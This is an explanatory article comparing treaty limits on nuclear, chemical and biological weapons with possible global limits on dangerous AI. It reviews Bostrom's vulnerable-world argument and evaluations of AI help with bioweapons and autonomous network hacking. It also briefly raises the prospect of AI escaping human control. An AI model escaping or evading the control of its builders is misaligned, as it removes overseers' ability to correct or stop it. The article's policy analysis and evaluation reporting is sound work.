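# Limits on Ownership of Mass-Killing Weapons and on Research and Sale of Dangerous AI

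## Terms, treaties and the points at which a regime can act

Limits on weapons of mass destruction are rules, mostly treaties, about who may own nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and what anyone may do to build, sell or use them. The oldest still in force is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, in which states gave up using chemical and biological weapons in war. Diplomats working on these limits took up artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2010s, starting with weapons that select targets without a human. They turned to general-purpose AI models later, as some of the models' own developers warned that a model might help someone make a pathogen or might escape human control. Anyone drafting rules for both weapons and AI starts with terms that diplomats wrote for bombs and gas shells, and some of those terms fit AI badly.

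### Weapons of mass destruction

The standard definition of a weapon of mass destruction (WMD) dates from 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments listed the weapons outside its remit: atomic explosives, weapons that spread radioactive material, deadly chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to those. Zaleski (2011), in *New Types and Systems of WMD*, calls it odd that a body for conventional arms wrote the definition. TIME's *ARMAMENTS* reported that Franklin Lindsay, one of the commission's American advisers, proposed a looser definition, covering any invention that could kill and destroy "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". His test could easily have included software, but under the commission's wording, something must be a weapon before its effect matters.

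Governments have made one long attempt to base a treaty on the clause on future weapons, and it went poorly. In 1975 the Soviet Union asked the General Assembly for a treaty against all new types of WMD, but its draft did not define them. The next year Soviet diplomats argued that the ban should apply from the research or experimental stage. Their examples included rays that affect the blood, infrasound that damages internal organs and weapons that act on heredity. Western governments would not ban weapons that nobody could specify, and the United States wanted separate agreements, each with a definite scope and a way to verify it. According to Zaleski, the talks narrowed to radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Moscow and Washington submitted a joint proposal on those in 1979. Negotiators still disagreed on scope and definitions in 1992, and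 the committee never met again. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) lists no treaty on radiological weapons among the arms control agreements in force on 1 January 2026, although the 1948 definition names these weapons. The clause therefore supplies little more than a category, and each ban has needed its own text.

The WMD label can still have legal effects. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty ban WMD from orbit and the ocean floor without a closed list of what counts. Kallenborn's *In Defense of 'WMD'* argues that a swarm of 1,000 armed autonomous drones, each with the explosive of one hand grenade, could kill on the scale of some chemical weapons and could not reliably tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle. If such a swarm is a WMD, both treaties already apply to it without new negotiations. Kallenborn admits that the figure of 1,000 is a rule of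 thumb that needs proper modelling.

The dispute over the term is sharper for AI more broadly. The consultancy Gladstone AI wrote of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" risks in a report commissioned by the US State Department, according to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024). Campaigners have reason to like such language because it moves opinion. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 per cent of Americans favoured military intervention in Syria, but 63 per cent did if the government used chemical weapons on civilians. Critics of the term point to Iraq in 2003, when one label covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the public could mistake a claim about the last two for a claim about nuclear weapons. The term also poses a difficulty for lawyers, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, because a treaty could identify chemical agents and ban them, whereas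 AI is not a single substance or weapon.

Gladstone's two adjectives describe different cases. A model that guides someone through growing a pathogen is an aid, and under the 1948 wording the pathogen is the weapon. Zarka (2026), in *Revolution or Evolution*, notes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally depended on physical materials, specialised facilities and human expertise. AI most directly affects the expertise, so rules for dual-use technology suit it better than a weapons ban does. An AI system that itself directs lethal force more plausibly counts as a future weapon in the commission's sense. Superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, is the hardest case because it might cause the harm people fear without using anything built as a weapon.

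### Dual-use, arms control and non-proliferation

A dual-use item serves both civilian and military purposes, or both harmless and harmful ones. Plutonium is the standard example. SIPRI estimates that the world had 565 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2025, of which 140 tonnes were in weapons or available for them. Much of the rest came from power-station fuel, and every state with a civilian nuclear industry can produce material for a bomb. AI is dual-use to an extreme degree. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible for that reason, but leaves room for rules on particular uses.

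Arms control means agreed limits on developing, owning, transferring or using weapons. Under New START, for example, the United States and Russia each kept to a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until the treaty expired in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* repeats an older, wider definition, which includes "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely or less terrible.

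Non-proliferation has the narrower aim of keeping a weapon from reaching more holders while some may keep it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 kept their weapons and every other member promised never to acquire any. Non-proliferation can succeed even when arms control fails. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and SIPRI found that all nine strengthened their arsenals in 2025.

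### Where a rule can act

A regime can restrict a weapon's research, production, ownership, transfer or use, and the stage it chooses determines what enforcers have to look for. Rules on research have the advantage of applying before a weapon exists, but inspectors would have to examine scientific work that looks harmless and usually is. Production and ownership involve factories and stockpiles, which inspectors can count. Rules on transfer depend on sellers and customs officers, and they do not limit what the seller already has. Rules on use leave arsenals intact and are tested in wartime, when, CNAS argues, fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies more than international opinion does.

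| Instrument | Opened or adopted; in force | Membership | Stages covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968; 1970 | 191 states, counting North Korea | Production, ownership and transfer of nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | 1972; 1975 | 190 states | Development, production, ownership, transfer |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | 1993; 1997 | 193 states | Development, production, ownership, transfer, use |
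| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Binding on all UN members | Production, ownership, transfer and use of WMD by non-state actors |
| Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) | 2013; 2014 | 118 states | Sale and transfer of conventional arms |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | 1981; 1983 | More than 120 states | Mainly use; transfer for some weapons |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 42 states | Export of conventional arms and dual-use goods; not legally binding |

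The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes North Korea among the 191 NPT parties because the legality of its 2003 withdrawal remains in dispute. SIPRI counts 190 parties to the BWC after two accessions in 2025, while *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 189. The ATT figure is from August 2026 and comes from Solmirano's *Status of Participation* (2026). Another 25 states have signed the ATT without joining, and one of those no longer intends to join. The World Trade Organization counts 42 Wassenaar states, and the chair's statement from the Wassenaar Arrangement (2025) mentions membership applications still under review.

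Large membership and wide coverage do not always go together. The Chemical Weapons Convention has both. The Arms Trade Treaty has 118 members, but SIPRI notes that key arms suppliers and recipients remain outside it. The Wassenaar Arrangement is small by design.

The most important gap for AI is at the first stage, research, which no instrument in the table restricts as such. The BWC and CWC come closest by banning development, but even those bans depend on purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine but not to arm a missile.

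Another gap is that treaties bind states, not the companies that build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The nearest precedent is Resolution 1540, which obliges every government to pass and enforce domestic laws that keep WMD from private hands.

### Compute, algorithms, data and weights

Developers make a modern AI model from compute, algorithms and data. Compute is processing power, supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Algorithms are the methods for building and training the model, and they spread through papers, code and the engineers who know them. Data is the material the model learns from, much of it text from the public internet.

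Compute is the easiest of these to measure. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and for the common kind of language model a rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token: about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to correct the model.

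For a model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of data, the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, so 16,000 of them would need about 65 days. Analysts often measure a mixed stock of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. A project of that size draws megawatts of power and is hard to hide from a government that is looking. Better algorithms let later developers reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, so a threshold fixed in law then covers less than lawmakers intended.

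After training, the example model is a file of 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. It fits on a single drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit line in about eleven minutes. The developer needed 16,000 chips to train it, but anyone who obtains a copy can compress it to one byte per weight and run it on one server with eight H100s.

AI chips and model weights differ from warheads in how easily they can be copied and moved. To copy a warhead, a state must find several more kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium and work them in facilities that inspectors and satellites can watch. Having one warhead barely helps it get the material for the next. The owner of a chip cannot use it to make another, and only a handful of firms can manufacture the most advanced kind. But factories produce chips by the million, they fit in a suitcase, and an owner can rent them over the internet to a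 customer on another continent, so the user of a chip may not be its owner. Model weights are a file, which can be copied perfectly at almost no cost. A thief can take a copy and leave the original in place, and an owner who promises to delete the weights cannot prove that no copy survives. According to the Hoover Institution essay, inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and watch their destruction, but algorithms leave few physical traces.

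Of the older weapons, a pathogen is most like a file, because a small sample can be cultured into a large one. The owner of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, has given up all control over copying. A drafter therefore has large physical objects to regulate when writing rules on the production of a powerful model, but very few when writing rules on its ownership.

### AI has no comparable global regime

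As of December 2026, no global treaty limits who may own advanced AI chips or model weights, and no international body has the power to inspect the companies that train frontier models. People have proposed both. Chesterman's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) sketched an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert it to bombs. In 2023, three founders of OpenAI called for an IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general backed the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for one institution had faded less than a year later. It forecast a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping bodies with different members and tasks and none in charge of the rest.

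States have since built what looks like the early stage of such a patchwork. UN members agreed in 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States objected to global governance of AI, saying it would slow innovation and help authoritarian governments. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, judged many of the talks exploratory and still focused on terms and concerns. Binding law exists below the global level, most notably the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Experts from the CCW's member states have met on autonomous weapons since 2017, and in September 2025 a group of 42 states said it was ready to negotiate an instrument. The experts had still not agreed whether to include the word "lethal" in the definition of such a weapon.

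## Choosing which weapons and AI capabilities to restrict

A global regime would require states to spend money, reveal secrets and give up some freedom of action, so its drafters need a reason for having one before they decide what it should cover. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented.

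### Bostrom's argument, premise by premise

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need materials that are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a history of "easy nukes", in which glass, metal and a battery would have been enough. In that history, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the US government had closed every physics department, some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason. Foreign scientists would have made the discovery on their own. Once attacks on cities began, governments could have seized glass and batteries, but never all of them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant police surveillance.

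The general argument takes six steps:

1. Research will continue, because stopping it everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe.
2. At some point it may produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely in the world as now organised.
3. Somebody will use them, because motives vary and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
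4. Secrecy, limits on materials, deterrence and extra caution each stop some of these dangers, but none is a general solution.
5. Two capacities together would stop most of them: policing that can intercept almost any individual, and global governance that can bind states.
6. Both take years to build and the warning may be short, so it is risky to wait until the danger is visible.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He calls the world's current organisation the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals, no mechanism reliably settles disputes between states over vital interests, and motives differ widely. He considers the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident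 that it is false.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which is over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Reducing their number helps less than one would expect. Suppose a new weapon devastates civilisation once enough people use it, and that this threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere across *m* orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing users then lowers the chance of devastation by log₁₀2 ÷ *m*, or about 0.3 ÷ *m*. That is ten percentage points if *m* is three and five if it is six, in line with Bostrom's rough figure of 5 to 10 per cent.

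Lone killers are only one of several dangers. In the "safe first strike" scenario, whichever state attacks first survives, so frightened governments attack. In the "worse global warming" scenario, many people each do slight damage for private gain. A physics experiment could also destroy the planet through bad luck, even after everyone had sensibly agreed to run it. Watching citizens closely helps against lone killers but does little to stop a government that wants to strike first, so anyone drafting restrictions has to know which of these dangers a given AI capability resembles.

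### Objections and replies

Bostrom's most extreme example of policing is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones and AI software screens the recordings. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) objects that such a system could lead to repression that would itself be a disaster, and that no UN body could persuade every government to allow it. Thierer also unfairly claims that Bostrom decides the sacrifice is worth it. Bostrom lists despotism, conformity and a captured world government among the dangers, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

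Bostrom's suggestion that states build the system and leave it mostly idle is weak, because whoever takes power later would inherit it. Drafters can better reply that many dangers can be controlled without watching everybody. For example, Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that laboratories need not own the machines.

Thierer also argues that a regime would prevent discoveries. People learn by trial and error, and a rule that makes developers prove safety in advance stops that learning. The basic science behind good and bad robots is largely the same, so a scientist under permanent watch may drop useful projects too. Bostrom accepts much of this. He rejects a general halt and recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. His example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that would make bombs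 easier to build and, at best, make nuclear power slightly cheaper. The benefit and the danger are easy to weigh in that case, but much harder to weigh for a general-purpose AI model, where one training run produces both.

The threat may be exaggerated. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Thierer complains of "threat inflation" and points out that nobody knows how much treaties held back nuclear weapons and how much the cost of making them did. Software has no such cost barrier. Thierer takes this as a reason to doubt that treaties can work on AI, but it is equally a reason to worry more about AI. Neither side could settle the matter by argument in 2023, and measurements of what models can do have since become better evidence than argument.

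Thierer thinks the remedy for risky technology is usually more technology. Protective technologies do sometimes counter destructive ones, and Bostrom wants states to fund disease monitoring and better detection of secret weapons programmes. But he doubts that this always works, because a protective technology may be far harder to develop than the destructive one, or arrive years later.

Another objection is that restrictions are futile because rivals will not give up what they fear the other side is building, and some will cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale. Bostrom draws a similar lesson from the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He concludes that governments should start early, while Thierer concludes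 that they should keep talking and match their adversaries' capabilities. The history supports either conclusion, and the choice probably depends on whether states can be brought to give up the particular weapon or capability.

### When states give up a weapon

In their CNAS study of arms control, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They ask whether a limit is desirable and whether it is feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horror, which they take to include harm to political or strategic stability. Feasibility depends on how clear the limit is, whether states are able to comply, whether they can check on one another, and how many of them have to agree.

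| Test | A success | A failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military value | Blinding lasers: the ban still lets armies dazzle an enemy temporarily | Nuclear disarmament: owners think the weapon too valuable to surrender |
| Perceived horror | Chemical weapons: useful in battle, yet most armies have renounced them | Crossbows: the medieval Church condemned them and rulers went on buying them |
| Clarity | Poison gas: "no gas" needs no interpretation | Bombing: the rules allowed some targets, and air forces moved on to the others |
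| Ability to comply | Intermediate-range missiles: Washington and Moscow destroyed theirs in peacetime under a 1987 treaty | Submarines: captains could not follow the rules on merchant ships without exposing themselves |
| Verification | Strategic missiles in the 1970s: each superpower watched the other by satellite | Biological weapons: no inspectors, and a vast secret Soviet programme |
| Number of states | Missile defences: a treaty between two states lasted from 1972 to 2002 | Cluster munitions: Russia, Ukraine and the United States stayed outside the 2008 ban |

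The last entry is debatable. In 2022, CNAS counted the cluster munitions ban as largely successful, but Russia and Ukraine have both fired these weapons in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

Military value matters most in this scheme. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states have kept them because they are decisive. Legal form matters surprisingly little. The Australia Group, an informal, non-binding arrangement among exporting countries, has restrained trade in the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. Fear of retaliation matters more than legal form, which is why Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War but never against powers that could respond with gas.

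Changing technology also makes bans hard to word. In 1899, delegates at The Hague banned projectiles that spread gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters, which the wording did not cover. CNAS therefore advises negotiators to base early bans on a weapon's intended effect, as they did for lasers meant to blind, and to leave out technical details that will change.

A weapon's military value is easy to call low after armies have given it up but much harder to estimate beforehand, so the tests work better as a list of questions than as a method of prediction.

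### Four candidates

The scores below run from 1 to 3, where 3 means the condition favours an agreement. They are rough judgements for comparison.

| Candidate | Low military value | Perceived horror | Clarity | Ability to comply | Verification | Few states needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massed anti-personnel drones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
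| AI help with biological weapons | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Superintelligence | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Adding up the rows would be a mistake, because one very low score can sink a treaty that does well on everything else.

Massed drones score worst. An inspector cannot see from the outside whether a drone chooses its own targets, so CNAS suggests that states worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. That would raise the scores for clarity and verification, but armies would have to give up far more, and Russia and Ukraine both depend on small armed drones now. Negotiators at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have so far sought a narrower rule. Judges would also disagree about the score for horror. Kallenborn's comparison of a large swarm with chemical weapons supports a 3, while some of the scholars Thierer cites expect robotic weapons to reduce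 casualties by striking more precisely.

Restricting AI in nuclear launch decisions would require agreement among only nine states, and most leaders don't want to hand the decision to a machine. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. For these reasons it seems the easiest case, although an adversary could not observe a breach. People would also disagree about the military value of automating launch decisions. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to automate retaliation, and that reason would be stronger if new technology made missile submarines easy to track, as in Bostrom's first-strike scenario. How clear a ban is depends on what it covers. A ban on AI giving the order is simple to write, but software that reports to a president that an attack is under way may determine the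 decision just as surely.

The desirability scores for biological weapons are high because states have already renounced the weapons themselves. The dispute is over how much AI helps people make them. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), non-experts using AI models were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as people with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI checked the protocols' feasibility in a laboratory.

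*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues of whether AI models help novices do actual laboratory work. The trial gave 153 students with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a biosafety laboratory, half of them with access to leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Students with access did about 1.4 times as well across the tasks, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with no benefit or a large one. The models dated from mid-2025 and are now several generations old.

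Specialists may gain more than novices. In an Anthropic test, doctoral-level biologists scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully viable. AI agents are also taking over some of the computer work. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared agents with biologists with doctorates and at least two years of coding experience. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity.

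Nobody has shown AI taking a beginner all the way to a weapon. On present evidence, trained biologists seem the more pressing concern, although no published trial has measured how much AI improves their laboratory work. This affects what to restrict. Knowledge of virology is a poor target because vaccine researchers need it too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* finds that neither chatbot refusals nor removing dangerous training data is robust enough alone against capable coding agents, and recommends several layers of defence. Consistent with this, AISI found in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked, but that the effect might not survive further training by a user.

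### Superintelligence and the call to prohibit it

Superintelligence does not yet exist, so a judge has to work from trends, and hacking tests provide one of the clearest. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a harder network with no deliberate way in.

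AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) lists 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra initial access, and nobody was defending the network, so an attack on an alert company would be harder.

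AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. These models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category. Skill at hacking also falls far short of superiority at every cognitive task. But a threshold based on the best performance in April would have been out of date by December.

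In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would remain until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Researchers have also drafted an international agreement to halt such work.

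One good argument for the ban is that states give up a weapon more easily before their armed forces depend on it. Another comes from Bostrom's variation on the Manhattan Project. Early in that project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations ruled it out. Bostrom supposes that they had instead found a 1 per cent chance and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would. A company or government that expects a rival to build superintelligence first is in a similar position, and an agreement that binds both would remove this reason to take the risk.

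Opponents have a strong case on definitions. There is no known way to measure when a model becomes superintelligent, and a rule based on intent would cover companies that advertise the goal but miss any that pursue it under another name. Requiring scientific consensus that such a system is safe may also be circular, if nobody can establish this without building something close to it. Supporters can answer that regulators ask for evidence before a drug or a reactor goes into use, although those regulators have agreed tests to apply.

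Thierer had attacked the same institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Thierer argued that governments, which were then spending heavily on more computing power, would ignore it. The evidence since then mostly supports that forecast. Thierer also claimed that researchers can do AI work on ordinary consumer hardware. This is true of running many models, but training the largest ones takes thousands of specialised chips. Superintelligence therefore gets a 2 for verification.

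The 1 for military value is the score most open to challenge, because it assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. If the builder would lose control, the system has no military value and the score should be 3. Much of the disagreement about the ban is over whether the builder would keep control, and governments will not see the ban as in their own interest until they have an answer they believe.

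### How a bad choice shows itself

Some bans succeed because nobody wanted the weapon. CNAS found that prohibitions on arming new places, such as the Moon, held only where the line was clear and weapons there had little military value. When a ban is of this kind, governments sign it quickly, and none cancels a programme or changes a budget. Drafters can find out beforehand whether a ban would change anything by asking each government what it would have to stop doing. A ban that changes nothing can still be worth having, because later agreements often build on earlier ones. A pledge on nuclear launch decisions might be useful for that reason.

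The opposite mistake is to ban what everyone already has, like the governments confiscating window glass in Bostrom's story. Exceptions multiply, ordinary users become violators, and only people who were already careful obey the rule. AI capabilities can become this widespread quickly. In mid-2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that the finding does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed models' abilities. Even if they do so in two years, the Chemical Weapons Convention took twice that long to go from signature to entry into force.

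## Limiting who may own nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

States have limited ownership of these weapons in four ways: banning a weapon for everyone, banning it for all but a few states, placing the dangerous material under public or international ownership, and making private possession a crime. Most governments are subject to several of these rules at once. Britain, for example, is allowed to own nuclear weapons but has renounced chemical weapons and imprisons citizens who make them.

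### A ban for everyone

The Biological Weapons Convention came first, in 1972, three years after Richard Nixon gave up the American biological arsenal. Its members promised never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" such weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). They also had to destroy any they had or convert them to peaceful uses.

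The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in the copy published by the University of Oslo, obliges each member to destroy chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses", any others under its jurisdiction or control, and any that it abandoned in another member's territory. A rule on ownership alone would have let a state store an ally's weapons or disown shells it had left abroad. Under the rule on abandoned weapons, Japan is still paying to recover chemical munitions that its army left in China in 1945.

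Both treaties had to deal with the fact that many poisons and germs have honest uses, and that chemists can invent agents that are on no list. The drafters' answer was the general purpose criterion, which bans an agent by its intended purpose. The OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that implements the chemical convention, publishes the full definition of a chemical weapon. It has these parts:

- **"Toxic chemicals and their precursors".** A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage of making one. The definition therefore starts with much of the chemical industry inside it.
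- **"except where intended for purposes not prohibited".** The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as farming, medicine and research; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on poisoning, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. A toxic chemical held for any other purpose is a weapon.
- **"as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".** Inspectors cannot see an intention, but they can weigh a stock. A company with 50 tonnes of nerve agent owns a chemical weapon even if it sincerely believes it is doing medical research.
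- **Munitions, devices and equipment "specifically designed" for chemical attack.** An ordinary artillery gun falls outside this, but a shell built to spread gas falls inside it. The shell counts even when empty, because the definition applies to the parts "together or separately".

The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check but do not limit the ban. Chlorine, which cities use to disinfect drinking water, is not on the schedules, yet a chlorine bomb is a chemical weapon. In 2018 attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent that was not on the schedules either. The convention already banned it as a weapon, and members added its chemical family to the schedules the following year.

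The criterion is weakest where a permitted purpose is vague, as with law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention's members did not settle whether this counted as law enforcement until 2021, when they voted that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count.

The biological version of the criterion covers agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes. It has no schedules and sets no numerical limits. Such limits would mean less here than for chemicals, because living agents multiply. Toxins, however, cannot reproduce, and a legal note from the United Nations points out that this, together with chemists' ability to synthesise some of them, is why both the biological and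 chemical weapons conventions cover them.

The clause on biological munitions does not mention protective purposes, which led to a dispute. In the late 1990s the CIA had a contractor build a replica of a Soviet biological bomblet to learn how it worked. American officials called the project defensive. Critics replied that the treaty bans munitions designed for hostile use, whatever the builder's motive. No body had the authority to settle the dispute.

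### How much of a banned chemical a laboratory may have

Schedule 1 of the chemical convention lists the most dangerous chemicals, which have little or no civilian use. States still wanted some of them for medicine or to test protective equipment and antidotes, so the drafters added numerical limits to the purpose test for these chemicals. The limits below come from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

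| Holder | Limit on Schedule 1 chemicals | Permitted purposes | International inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole state | 1 tonne held at any time; 1 tonne acquired in any year | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | Through the facilities below |
| Its single small-scale facility | Within the national tonne | The same four | Yes |
| One separate protective facility | 10 kg made per year | Protective | Yes |
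| Other approved facilities | Over 100 g and up to 10 kg made per year, each | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Yes |
| A small laboratory | Under 100 g made per year | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No |

Suppose a state starts the year with 400 kg. Its small-scale facility makes 550 kg, its protective facility makes the full 10 kg it is allowed, and 20 university laboratories make 90 g each, or 1.8 kg in total. The state has acquired 561.8 kg, which leaves 438.2 kg of its annual allowance. But if nobody has used any, it now holds 961.8 kg and may add only 38.2 kg before reaching the ceiling on holdings. The protective facility must stop until next year. Each university laboratory may make a little under 10 g more, but not for testing gas masks, because the exemption for small laboratories excludes protective work.

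Only the national one-tonne limit applies to the amount held. The facility limits apply to annual production, so a laboratory that made 90 g a year and used none would have 450 g after five years without breaking its limit. National law therefore has to limit what each facility holds. Under the British government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, anyone holding a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence, with narrow exemptions for uses such as certain cancer treatments and diagnostic kits. Officials and defence scientists visit the site first, a police adviser reviews its security, and the licence caps how much the site may hold at once.

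A tonne is tiny compared with military stockpiles. Eight states declared chemical arsenals totalling 72,304 tonnes of agent under the convention, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all of it. Russia had the largest stock, nearly 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017. The United States had almost 28,000 tonnes and finished on 7 July 2023. Both finished years after the original deadline of 2007, which could be extended only to 2012.

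The Chemical Weapons Convention has eliminated more weaponry than any other limit on ownership, but the total covers only declared weapons. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013, and inspectors later found that its declaration was incomplete. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention. Biological weapons have no equivalent total because the treaty banning them has no system for declaring and verifying stocks.

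### A ban for all but a few

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The treaty gives them different duties from other parties, but it does not grant them or anyone else a right to own nuclear weapons.

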